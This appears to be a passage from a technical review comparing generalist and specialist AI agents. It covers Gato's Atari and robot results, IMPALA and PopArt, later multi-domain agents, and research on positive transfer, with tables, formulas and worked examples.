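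Gato learned by imitation, and how much this matters depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, also trained networks on fixed recordings, but had them estimate the reward each action would lead to and favour the better actions. On a simulated stacking task where only 28% of the recorded attempts succeeded, imitation succeeded 11% to 17% of the time and the reward-based method about 55%. On a real robot, imitation succeeded in 7% of trials and the reward-based method in 70%, which rose to 93% after they repeatedly added the robot's own attempts to the training data. When the recordings came from near-experts, as most of Gato's did, the two methods' results were much closer.

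### What "450 of 604 tasks" means

Reed and colleagues report that Gato passed 50% of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Their table of training data lists 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and eight vision and language datasets, which they count as one task each. The datasets have no expert agent to set a score of 100%, so only control tasks can be among the 450. Using 596 as the total raises the share only slightly, from 74.5% to 75.5%.

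The mix of tasks matters more. DM Lab levels account for 254 of the 596 control tasks, or 43%. Another 110 come from four versions of the same set of simulated bodies, the DM Control Suite. The 51 main Atari games make up less than 9%, so Gato could miss the 50% mark on all of them and still reach it on 450 tasks.

Gato's average score, as a percentage of the expert score, varied widely by domain. It was 93.2% on BabyAI (where an agent follows instructions in a simple grid world), 87.0% on Meta-World, 63.6% on the standard Control Suite tasks, and 30.9% on the main Atari games.

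### The same network trained only on Atari

Although Gato's average on Atari was low, it equalled or beat the average human in 23 games and scored more than twice the human average in 11 of them. The expert agents play some games so much better than people that Gato could match the human average with a fraction of the expert score. The Atari-only network did far better than Gato.

| | Gato | Atari-only network |
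|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.18 billion | 1.18 billion |
| Share of training on the 51 main Atari games | 9.5% | 100% |
| Games at or above the average human score | 23 | 44 |

A network trained on this data almost certainly could not pass the human average in more than 44 games, because the agents that made the recordings scored below that average in the other seven. The Atari-only network therefore passed the human average in every game where those agents did, while Gato fell short in 21 of those 44 games.

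The Atari-only network specializes in one domain, but it still plays 51 games with one set of weights, so playing many Atari games doesn't explain Gato's weaker Atari results, at least by this measure. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) supports this with a different learning method. Its single network for 26 Atari games had a higher mean score than 26 separately trained networks, though a slightly lower median.

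Reed and colleagues trained a second specialist on all 50 Meta-World tasks. It had 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, and succeeded 96.6% of the time. Gato's 87.0% is a percentage of the expert score on 45 tasks, and Gato also received information from the physics simulator that the specialist didn't have, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure the cost of breadth. The specialist's result shows that a small network can learn dozens of related robot tasks.

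### Too little capacity, or too little practice?

Reed and colleagues took the Atari result as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. On this view, 1.18 billion parameters are enough for Atari alone, but not for Atari and all of Gato's other tasks. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a physical robot in real time.

A comparison of three network sizes gives this some support. Networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters were trained on the same mixture of tasks, and the larger ones had a clearly higher average score after any given number of tokens. But larger networks often learn more from each token even when they have only one task, so they would also help if Gato's problem were too little training. There were also no Atari-only networks at the two smaller sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gap between the generalist and the specialist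 shrinks with size.

The rival explanation is that Gato had less practice at Atari. It trained for one million updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in all. The main Atari set made up 9.5% of these, roughly 50 billion tokens, which is about 40 passes through the recordings. Another 10% came from a second Atari set, with alternative games and randomly varied difficulty. A network that spent all million updates on the main set would make more than 400 passes. Reed and colleagues don't state how long their Atari specialist trained, so we don't know how much more practice it had than Gato, but it could have been ten times as much or more.

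Forty passes gave Gato many chances to see each recording, but the mask makes Atari's influence smaller than its 9.5% share of the training sample suggests. An Atari action is a single token that follows a whole screen of image patches, so at most about one Atari token in twenty counts towards the loss, whereas every token in a text sequence does. Plain text was 6.7% of the training sample, less than the main Atari set, but it contributed more than ten times as many tokens to the loss.

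Training the Atari-only network for just 95,000 updates could help separate the explanations, because it would then see as much of the main Atari set as Gato did. If it still passed the human average in about 44 games, lack of practice couldn't explain the gap, which would have to come from limited capacity or interference from the other tasks. If it passed in only about 23, the other tasks lowered Gato's Atari results only by taking up training time. Testing the role of capacity would require training larger versions of both networks to see whether the gap closes. Until someone runs these experiments, the 21-game gap is what Gato lost to breadth at equal network size, and the loss at equal Atari data is unknown.

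Results from later agents suggest that size is probably not the whole answer. JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters and averaged 31.1% of the expert score on Atari, about the same as Gato. Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution with this comparison because they had to use their own experts to define 100%. Their expert in the game Asterix scored about 3,700, while the best agents reach nearly a million. Comparing JAT with human players avoids that problem, and JAT beat the average person in 21 of 57 games.

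A much larger network didn't gain much either. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) adapted a text-and-image model of about 7 billion parameters to games, robots and phone apps. It reached 32.7% of the expert score on 44 Atari games. In their comparison, an Atari-only system trained with reinforcement learning on recorded play scored 85%. Having six times as many parameters as Gato clearly wasn't enough to close the gap, though this isn't a clean test of size because the demonstrations and training also differed from Gato's.

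Springenberg and colleagues used Gato's own Control Suite recordings and a network of about one billion parameters, close to Gato's size. It reached 75.8% of the expert score by imitating successful episodes, compared with Gato's 63.6%, and their best reward-based version reached 92.1%. The network had a newer design and learned only 132 tasks, all of them robot control, so some of the gain may come from its narrower training. A network of this size evidently has enough capacity for over a hundred control tasks.

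The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from experiments with robot arms. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) trained generalists of 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters and compared both with networks trained on one task each. The smaller generalist matched the single-task networks on simple stacking but did worse at building towers. The larger one did better than they did at both towers and pyramids. Capacity can therefore determine whether a generalist does better or worse than single-task networks on a hard task, but we can't infer from this how many of Gato's 21 games more capacity would recover.

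### Four tasks kept out of training

If a network learns something generally useful from many tasks, it should learn a new task faster. Reed and colleagues tested this on four held-out tasks, each from a different domain. They fine-tuned networks on a limited number of demonstrations, using the 364-million-parameter design to save computation. The networks had been pretrained on all the other data, only on data from the new task's domain, only on text and images, or not at all.

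| New task | Pre-trained on all data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Best | Second best | No better than scratch |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | Best, by a small margin | Second best | Worse than scratch |
| Collecting apples (DM Lab) | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Better than scratch |
| Boxing (Atari) | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch |

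The difference between the first two columns of results shows how much training on data from outside the task's own domain helped. It is positive for cartpole and assembly. For the apple task, DM Lab data alone brought the network close to the maximum reward, which left little room for improvement from other domains. This task does show some transfer from photographs and captions to a simulated 3D world, probably because DM Lab's images look fairly natural. Cartpole and assembly don't use images, which may be why text and pictures didn't help there.

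In Boxing, random starting weights worked better than any of the pre-trained ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game's images are too unlike the rest of the data. That can only be right if they're also unlike the images in other Atari games, because pre-training on those didn't help either. One game is too little evidence to conclude that transfer to Atari always fails. But if Atari games generally gain little from training on other tasks, then most of Gato's training time, which went to those tasks, did little to improve its Atari play.

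The four tests can't establish how well Gato generalises, because they cover only one task per domain and the network had already trained on closely related tasks in each case. Springenberg and colleagues saw no strong signs of transfer between their 132 control tasks, and thought that more overlap between the tasks would help.

### Stacking blocks with a real arm

Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato could learn a new task on a real robot arm. In training, the arm had always stacked a red object on a blue one. The researchers then recorded 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. This network usually moved the arm towards the blue object and sometimes lifted it,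 but almost never built a stable stack.

This is strong evidence that earlier training helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it is little evidence about breadth, because Gato's earlier training included a lot of stacking with the same kind of arm. Reed and colleagues also tested the effects of earlier training and breadth separately, in simulation, on the original stacking task. Again using 364 million parameters, they found that a network pre-trained only on stacking adapted best overall, ahead of one pre-trained on everything. Larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the 79-million-parameter version was clearly the weakest.

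Bousmalis and colleagues later repeated the blue-on-green test with a network of Gato's size that had trained only on building structures with robot arms. It reached 88% with the same 500 demonstrations. Gato had never trained with these objects, which gave the newer network an advantage, but Gato had the extra simulated examples. When the researchers added other robot tasks, such as lifting and inserting gears, the network improved on the tasks it already knew. Training on a wider variety of related tasks therefore helped this robot, but there is no sign that training on Atari and captions did.

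Breadth barely reduced Gato's average success rate on the standard version of the stacking task. With identical robots and test conditions, Gato succeeded 78% of the time and specialist networks succeeded 79% of the time. The gap varied widely across the five sets of objects. Gato was 17 points behind on the first set (58% versus 75%) and 8 points ahead on the last (96% versus 88%).

In late 2026, generalist robot models still sometimes perform worse than specialists on the tasks the specialists were trained on. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model trained on 12 tasks outperformed one trained on all 100 when tested on those 12. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that single-task experts did slightly better on average on the tasks they were trained on.

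## Other agents trained on many games and robot tasks

Gato played Atari much worse than a network of the same size that trained only on Atari. Other multi-task agents have had mixed results. Four years before Gato, DeepMind used one learning algorithm, IMPALA, to train a generalist on 30 tasks in 3D worlds and another on 57 Atari games. The 3D generalist did slightly better than separately trained specialists, but the Atari generalist did far worse. Later studies suggest that the outcome depends mostly on how much data the specialists have and how similar the tasks are, though part of the Atari generalist's shortfall came from a training problem that researchers have since learned to correct.

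### IMPALA: a small gain in 3D worlds, a large loss on Atari

In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained networks by reinforcement learning. Many copies of an agent play at once and send recordings of their play to a central program, which updates one set of weights. To train a generalist, the researchers assigned some of the copies to each task. The network isn't told which task it is doing and has to infer what to do from what it observes. It learns from rewards instead of specialists' demonstrations, so it isn't limited by imitation as Gato was.

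The 30 tasks, called DMLab-30, all take place in DM Lab, the 3D environment that later supplied many of Gato's tasks. The specialists were 30 separate networks of the same design, with about 1.6 million parameters each. Espeholt and colleagues scored each task as a percentage of human performance and capped each score at 100%, so that a very high score on one task couldn't offset failures on several others. The specialists averaged 44.5% and the generalist 46.5%.

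Another version of the generalist reached 49.4%, but its settings were tuned automatically during training, an advantage the specialists lacked. The fairer margin is therefore 2 points. Even that might disappear if each specialist had settings chosen for its own task, because the researchers chose one group of settings for all 30 tasks. The generalist didn't benefit from a larger training budget. The tuned version led throughout training when it had the same total amount of play as the specialists combined, and it had a thirtieth of their combined parameters.

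The individual scores vary much more than the averages. The tuned generalist scored higher on 19 tasks, the specialists scored higher on eight, and they tied on three. The generalist won all four tasks that involve language. It also won three of the four laser-tag tasks, in which the specialists had learned almost nothing. The specialists won all three "natlab" tasks. In the one with a fixed map, the specialist reached 94% of human performance and the generalist 29%, perhaps because a network trained on only one task can use all its capacity to memorise the map.

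On Atari, each specialist played 200 million frames of its game, and the generalist played 200 million frames of every game, or 11.4 billion in total. The generalist's mean score was 177% of the human level, compared with 958% for the specialists. Its median score was 59.7%, compared with 187% for Reactor, an earlier algorithm that trains one network per game.

The Atari generalist did outscore the IMPALA specialists in some games. The specialists scored zero in Enduro and Freeway, while the generalist scored 971 and 21. Practice at other games may have helped it find its first rewards. But tuning could also explain the difference, because the generalist's settings were tuned automatically and the specialists' were fixed.

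### When games with large scores dominate training

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, traced much of IMPALA's trouble on Atari to the size of the rewards. IMPALA's network predicts the total future reward, or "return", from each situation. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

$$(G - v)\,\nabla v,$$

where $G$ is the return the agent actually got (partly estimated), $v$ is the predicted return, and $\nabla v$ shows how each weight affects the prediction. The part of the network that chooses actions learns from a similar formula, which also grows with the size of the returns.

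In Crazy Climber, the average return rose above 2,500 during training, while in Bowling it never passed 15. At those levels, a prediction that is 10% too low is off by more than 250 in Crazy Climber and at most 1.5 in Bowling. If the two games are otherwise alike, Crazy Climber changes the shared weights more than 160 times as much as Bowling does. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so a game it already plays well can influence the weights more than one it still plays badly.

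The usual remedy was to clip rewards to a small range, which changes the goal. If a game has only positive rewards, the agent learns to score as often as possible rather than to get the highest total score. Even after clipping, a game that gives small rewards constantly has much larger returns than one that gives a reward once a minute.

PopArt, the method that Hessel and colleagues adapted, rescales each game's returns instead. For each game $i$ it keeps a running average $\mu_i$ and a running measure of spread $\sigma_i$, and it replaces the error above with

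$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i ,$$

where $n_i$ is the network's prediction on the rescaled measure. The predicted return in the game's own points is $\sigma_i n_i + \mu_i$. An error of one typical spread now counts equally in Crazy Climber and in Bowling.

This creates a new problem, because the average and spread keep changing as the agent learns. Suppose the average is 10, the spread is 5 and the network outputs 2, which means a return of 20. If the average then rises to 20 and the spread to 10, the same output would mean 40, although nothing about the situation has changed. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in the last layer each time:

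$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'} .$$

In the example, the output becomes (5 × 2 + 10 − 20) / 10 = 0, which again means a return of 20.

| Tasks | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DMLab-30 (capped mean, training tasks) | 60.6% | 73.5% |

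With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing in at least half of the Atari games. PopArt gives the network a separate value prediction for each game, which adds some capacity, so Hessel and colleagues also tested the separate predictions without PopArt's rescaling. That version did slightly worse than plain IMPALA. The gain therefore came from balancing the games through rescaling, which let a network that had seemed too small for 57 games play them nearly twice as well.

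This is a reason to be cautious about the capacity explanation of Gato's Atari scores. Gato didn't learn from rewards, so it couldn't have had this exact fault, but its training was also unbalanced because its loss included far more text tokens than Atari actions.

Hessel and colleagues also report that their generalist beat 57 specialists trained with DQN on the same combined total of 11.4 billion frames, but the generalist used a newer algorithm. Its median was still well below Reactor's 187%, so the rescaling didn't show that one agent can learn all the Atari games without losing performance.

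### Learning from recordings and instructions

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) describes a single network that plays up to 46 Atari games at about human level. Like Gato, it learned only from recordings, but these included both poor and expert play. The network predicts returns as well as actions, and when it plays, it chooses actions associated with a high return. This makes recordings of mediocre play useful, because the network learns from them which actions tend to go badly.

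The Atari-only system far outscored the agent built by Szot and colleagues, which also learned robot and phone tasks. But the two systems differed in training data and learning method too, so the gap doesn't measure how much the broader training hurt that agent's Atari scores.

Szot and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with a smaller version of their Generalist Embodied Agent. They trained a text-and-image model of about 500 million parameters either on several domains together or on one domain alone. Every model got 40,000 updates, so the generalist spent only part of its training on any one domain. They also trained the generalist three more times with different random seeds, which affect the order of the data and other chance details.

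| Domain | All domains | One domain only | All domains, three further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick (a mobile robot fetches objects) | 57.0% | 54.5% | 46.5–53.0% |
| CALVIN (a robot arm at a table) | 48.0% | 35.5% | 42.5–44.5% |
| Procgen (16 video games) | 24.5% | 23.7% | 25.4–29.0% |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 50.5% | 48.9% | 48.4–50.1% |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 84.7% | 82.1% | 80.0–82.6% |

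Szot and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that training on all the data helps in every domain. The further runs support this only for CALVIN and Procgen. In Habitat Pick, all three did worse than the specialist, and in the other two domains some did better and some did worse. Each specialist was also run only once, so its score could be high or low by chance.

Even with those doubts, this is a good result for breadth, because the specialists had more training on their own domain. But that extra training probably helped little, because robot demonstrations are scarce, and a specialist that has already trained on a small set many times gains less from repeating it than from seeing something new.

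The specialists in this experiment had also begun as general models, and that mattered much more than whether training covered one domain or several. When Szot and colleagues trained the all-domain network from random weights, it scored 9.0% on Habitat Pick and 0% on CALVIN. Pre-training on text and images added 48 points in each case, although it also required far more data and computation.

In a second stage of training, the full agent practises three domains by reinforcement learning while continuing to imitate recordings from all domains. This raised its scores from 60.5% to 82.5% on Habitat Pick, from 36.1% to 44.0% on Procgen, and from 15.5% to 50.0% on a household planning task. Its score on Atari, which it didn't practise, fell from 40.3% to 32.7%. Szot and colleagues suggest that improving on the three practised domains made the network worse at Atari. The average for the unpractised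 domains still rose by a point.

The full agent beat some published specialists and lost to others, but these comparisons didn't match any budget. It succeeded in 94.7% of Meta-World trials, compared with 84% for a specialist that also began as a text-and-image model. On ManiSkill, another set of robot-arm tasks, it scored 13.6%, while specialists reached 47.8%. Those specialists had trained with reinforcement learning, which the generalist never did on ManiSkill. Specialists that only imitated the same demonstrations scored 6.5%, so the learning method probably explains more of the generalist's loss than breadth does.

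DeepMind's SIMA (2024) shows a clearer advantage for a generalist. It follows written instructions in a range of 3D video games, using the screen image and keyboard and mouse controls. Its average score was about two-thirds higher than that of similar agents trained on one game each. Those agents had the same data for their own game as SIMA did, but SIMA also had data from the other games. We would expect transfer here because the games share a lot, such as moving around in first person, opening menus and gathering materials. SIMA 2 (2025) roughly doubled SIMA's success rate, but it was built on Google's Gemini model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from breadth and how much from a stronger starting model.

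### Phone screens and robot arms in one network

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniActor*, tried the much less natural combination of operating phone apps and controlling a simulated robot arm. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter text-and-image model on each task alone and on both together. When they simply mixed the data, the model did worse on both tasks than when it was trained on each alone.

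| Benchmark | Separate networks | One network, mixed data | Early layers shared, later layers separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (robot arm) | 63.4% | 50.5% | 69.5% |
| AndroidControl, step-by-step instructions | 89.4% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| AndroidControl, overall goal only | 73.8% | 64.7% | 77.5% |
| GUI Odyssey (several apps) | 63.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |

In Yang and colleagues' solution, shown in the last column, both kinds of task use the same first eight layers of the language model, which mostly process the image and the instruction. Each kind has its own copy of the later layers, which produce the action. They chose this split because the two kinds of training changed the early layers more similarly than the later ones. The combined system beat the separate networks on three of the four benchmarks.

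It isn't a full generalist, because most of its language layers serve only one kind of task and someone has to specify which kind. It uses about as much computation per answer as an ordinary network of the same depth but has more weights to store. A version with almost no sharing should perform about as well as separate networks, yet it scored 59.5% on the robot tasks, 4 points below the robot-only network. Differences of 2 or 3 points could therefore come from details of training, though such details are less likely to explain the 13-point loss from plain mixing.

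Szot and colleagues had mixed phone and robot data without a loss that large. Their mixture also included navigation, games and other robots, and they used a learned code for robot movements, whereas Yang and colleagues divided each movement into equal intervals. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

### Pooling data from different robots

Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so sharing them between laboratories could be one of the most useful forms of breadth. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), by a large group of robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers trained a network called RT-1-X on part of this data, then sent the network to individual laboratories for testing.

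In laboratories with small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories with a lot of data, it did no better than a network of the same design trained only on that laboratory's data. RT-1-X was probably too small to learn everything in the pooled data, and a robot with plenty of its own data had little to gain from other robots' data to make up for this. RT-2-X, a far larger network, benefited from the pooled data in some of the laboratories with a lot of data. It had also learned from images and text on the web, so its advantage didn't come from size alone.

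In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) found the same benefit for small datasets in a simpler setting. They gave simulated agents in the BabyAI grid world different sets of moves. For example, some could only go forward and turn, while others could move diagonally. Each agent had too few demonstrations to learn its tasks well. The researchers pooled data from six agents to train a shared planner that predicts the next few states of the world. Each agent then used its own small network to turn those predictions into moves. Pooling improved task completion by up to 42% over training on one agent's data.

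The shared planner needs information about which agent it is planning for, or it may propose a diagonal step to an agent that can't take one. Both studies hold the robot's own data fixed and add data from others. This is the right comparison for a laboratory that can't afford to collect more demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether a thousand demonstrations from other robots would help as much as a thousand more from the laboratory's own robot.

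### Practising many robot tasks together

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, from November 2026, gives the most detailed recent comparison. The researchers started with π0.5, a general robot model that succeeded in about 30% of attempts at their tasks, and trained it further in simulation. Each task was to pick up one kind of object, such as a spatula or a box, in one room. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144, usually with ten rounds of training and 20 attempts per task in each round.

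They compared three ways of learning from this practice. The simplest was to fine-tune the robot model on its own successful attempts. The second left the robot model unchanged and trained a separate "critic" network to estimate how well an action would turn out. At each decision, the robot model generated 32 actions and the robot carried out the one with the highest estimate. The third trained the robot model itself to produce actions the critic rated highly.

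Single-task experts did slightly better on their own tasks, even though each task got the same amount of practice in both cases, so breadth itself slightly reduced performance. The reduction was larger on LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from one another and the critic that ranked actions for 64 tasks barely improved on the original model.

Joint practice needed less computation, though. With the second method, one run on 16 tasks achieved similar gains to 16 separate runs, using 2.9 times fewer training updates. These updates were to the critic, which is much smaller than the robot model. Both approaches used the same number of practice attempts, which is 3,200 at the usual settings (16 × 20 × 10). On a physical robot, those attempts would probably be the main expense, and joint training did not reduce their number.

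The case for breadth is stronger on tasks the models had not practised. After practising a single task, the models were worse than the original π0.5 at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more practice tasks, the two methods that use a critic did better than the original. The gains reached 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new rooms and 39 points for new objects. Fine-tuning on successful attempts helped much less.

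The kind of variety also mattered. Practising with one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while practising with eight objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. This makes sense because a new room mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object can require a different grip. Practice objects similar to the new one helped most. When the researchers increased the practice set from 64 tasks to 144, adding soap dispensers and salt shakers, the action-ranking method's success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%. The third method was the best overall, but its success with wine bottles was still only 12%, far below the original model's, evidently because changing the robot model's weights had damaged a skill it already had.

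On LIBERO, training on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on unseen ones, which often involved entirely different movements and goals. A critic already trained on 64 tasks started ahead of one with random weights on new tasks, but it lost its lead after one round and then fell behind.

The experiments also addressed the same problem as PopArt. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), Nauman and colleagues had reported that large critics can learn many tasks together if they predict a probability for each of a range of possible returns instead of a single number. In the 2026 experiments, critics of this kind performed poorly when trained on many tasks, and predicting a single number worked better. The researchers suspect that returns differ too much from task to task, but they didn't test that explanation. All of their results come from simulation, so the size of the gains on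 physical robots is unknown.

### Results by budget

Generalists did best where each task had little data and the other tasks were similar. They did worst in the plain mixture of phone and robot data and on Atari, where the games have little in common and each specialist had 200 million frames. In the table, "equal" refers to what was the same for the generalist and the specialists. Together, the specialists often had many more parameters than the generalist.

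| Comparison | What was equal | Result for the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Espeholt and colleagues, 30 tasks in 3D worlds | Total play; size of each network | Won by 2 to 5 points |
| Espeholt and colleagues, 57 Atari games | Play per game | Lost heavily |
| Hessel and colleagues, 57 Atari games | Total play | Won, against an older algorithm |
| SIMA, 3D video games | Data for each game | Won clearly |
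| Szot and colleagues, small agent, five domains | Network size; number of updates | Won two; three too close to call |
| Szot and colleagues, full agent against published specialists | Nothing | Mixed |
| Yang and colleagues, plain mixing | Network size | Lost all four benchmarks |
| Yang and colleagues, partly shared layers | Approximate cost per answer | Won three, lost one |
| *Open X-Embodiment*, small local datasets | The laboratory's own data | Won on average |
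| *Open X-Embodiment*, large local datasets | The laboratory's own data; network size | No gain |
| Hoepner and colleagues, grid-world agents | Each agent's own data | Won |
| 2026 robot study, practised tasks | Practice per task | Lost slightly |
| 2026 robot study, 16 practised tasks | Total practice | Similar gains with 2.9 times fewer updates |
| 2026 robot study, new rooms and objects | Practice per task | Won with enough varied tasks |
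| 2026 robot study, unseen LIBERO tasks | Practice per task | No gain over the original model |

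## Positive transfer: how learning one task can help with another

Joint training helped game-playing agents and robots most when each task had little data and the tasks were similar. Experiments on much smaller networks help to explain this, because they isolate three ways in which one task can help with another:

- Two tasks may depend on the same features, which are patterns that a network computes from its input, such as the edges in a photograph. A network that learns both tasks has to learn those features only once.
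- Extra tasks add data, which reduces overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidents of its training examples that don't hold for new ones.
- An easy task can teach a network the parts of a hard task that it would struggle to learn directly.

Training a language model on one subject often improves its performance on others. How much it helps depends heavily on the training method, and some of the apparent gains probably aren't transfer.

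### Shared features and extra data

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car from a strip of 32 pixels. Some learned only to steer, while others learned from the same images both to steer and to predict eight facts about each image, such as the positions of the road's edges and centre. The multitask networks made steering errors about 16% smaller than the best single-task networks. The single-task networks had an advantage in this comparison, because Caruana tried four sizes for them and only one for the multitask version.

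Steering depends on where the road is, and the extra labels train the network to find it. A feature that is hard to learn from one task may be easy to learn from another, and a shared network can use it for both. Caruana calls this "eavesdropping."

Caruana's pneumonia study shows the effect of extra data more clearly. He used records of 14,199 patients to train networks to identify those at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. The networks' inputs were limited to measurements available before admission. Laboratory results come too late to be inputs, but they can be used to train the networks to predict them as extra outputs. Adding these outputs cut errors by 6% to 12%, depending on the share of patients the network had to select, although the largest reductions weren't statistically significant.

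Whether a patient dies depends partly on luck, so it is a noisy guide to how ill the patient was. Laboratory results are noisy too, but for different reasons. If two signals reflect the same condition and have independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 29%. The network can therefore learn the feature more accurately from the same number of patients.

Extra outputs might also help for reasons other than transfer. For example, they might add random noise to training, which sometimes reduces overfitting. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra labels, so that each patient was paired with someone else's laboratory results. The benefit disappeared, which means it came from the information in the labels. Multitask networks also performed better when they were larger than all the single-task networks combined, so limited capacity didn't explain why they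 overfit less.

Joint training did not help every task. When a robot had to predict what its sensors would detect further along its path, joint training reduced the error by about a tenth at 8 metres but increased it by nearly 3% at 1 metre, though the increase was not statistically significant. Caruana suspected that joint training helps hard tasks most, possibly at the expense of easy ones, and suggested using a single-task network wherever it works better.

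### How many examples sharing can save

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how much data related tasks can save one another. Suppose that $n$ tasks share $k$ features, and that the part of the network that computes those features has $W$ weights. Each task also has a small output layer of its own, which combines the features into an answer. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed per task, $m$, is then

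$$m = O\!\left(k + \frac{W}{n}\right),$$

where $O$ means "at most roughly proportional to". Each task needs enough examples to learn its own use of the $k$ features, but all $n$ tasks divide the cost of learning the features themselves.

With 10 features and 10,000 weights, and ignoring the constant of proportionality, a task learned alone needs 10,010 examples. If 100 tasks share the features, each needs 110, for a total of 11,000 instead of about a million. Adding more tasks can't bring the number below 10 per task. These figures are upper limits, so they don't prove that sharing saves data, because learning the tasks separately might need fewer examples than the limit allows. But Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower limit for simplified networks whose units are either on or off.

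The saving depends on the tasks being related, meaning that one set of features works well for all of them. The formula gives the number of examples needed for training performance to reliably predict performance on new examples, but it doesn't guarantee that either will be good. If two tasks need different features, a network with room for only one set can do badly on both tasks, in training and on new examples. So Baxter's limit, which never rises as the number of tasks grows, is compatible with the large losses when Yang and colleagues mixed phone screens with robot arms.

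Baxter was most interested in tasks the network hasn't seen before. Once the network has good features, it needs only about $k$ examples to learn a new task from the same family, because it only has to learn the output layer. Reed and colleagues looked for this kind of benefit by keeping four tasks out of Gato's training. The theory guarantees the benefit only after training on a number of tasks proportional to $W$, which would be far too many for most networks. In practice, far fewer tasks can be enough. Baxter and Bartlett trained a network with several hundred thousand feature weights on 400 Japanese characters, and its features then worked for about 2,600 characters it had never seen.

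### Easy tasks as parts of a hard one

Sharing features and averaging out noise help most when data is scarce. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports a case where breadth helps even with unlimited data.

The tasks are based on parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input had 64 of these digits, or bits, plus four control bits that indicated which task to solve. Each of the four component tasks was to find the parity of a different group of 4 bits. The combined task was to find the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. The inputs did not indicate which bits belonged to which group, so the network had to learn this from the correct answers.

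Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks in equal proportion. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of them learned the combination, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the combination, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. These specialists had five times as much practice on the combination, since it made up a fifth of the other networks' training.

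Parity is hard to learn because changing any one of the 16 bits changes the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of them does no better than guessing. A network that starts from random weights therefore gets almost no indication of which adjustments would help. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose 4.

Once a network can find the four small parities, it only has to combine them to find the large one, which is about as hard as one of the component tasks. For example, if the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, their parities are odd, even, odd and even. Two of the four are odd, so the total, 10, is even.

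Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes the small parities and the second layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the combination much faster than networks with one. But 19 of the 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned it, so the component tasks must help in some other way too.

The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They also point out that many fields can be learned on their own; a self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to train on a huge collection of text. AlphaZero, likewise, learned chess from chess alone. Still, the experiment disproves the general claim that a network with enough capacity and data always learns a task best by training only on that task.

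### Making a narrow model from a broad one

Even when a skill requires broad training to learn, a specialist network may be able to perform it afterwards. Michaud and colleagues compared three ways to make a small specialist: training it from scratch on the narrow task, distilling it from a general model, and pruning a general model. Pruning removes parts of a network, and a little more training usually follows to repair the damage.

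The first experiment started with a network that recognised handwritten digits, and the aim was to make smaller networks that recognised only even digits with at least 97% accuracy. For a given network size, pruning generally needed less data than the other two methods. It could also produce smaller networks, while the other two didn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden units.

The results were similar for a language model that only had to predict Python code. At a given size, a pruned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta, needed much less further training data than a model trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. This is useful for someone who already has a general model, but the total amount of training wasn't equal, because the pruned network kept much of what Llama had learned from its very large training set, while the distilled network started from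 random weights.

Michaud and colleagues expected that removing the parts of Llama that mattered least for Python would work best. After some further training, removing parts at random worked about as well. Python skill seems to be spread across the network instead of confined to a few separable units. They describe the language-model results as tentative because they used a simple pruning method and didn't adjust the training settings for each model size.

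### Does learning code improve reasoning?

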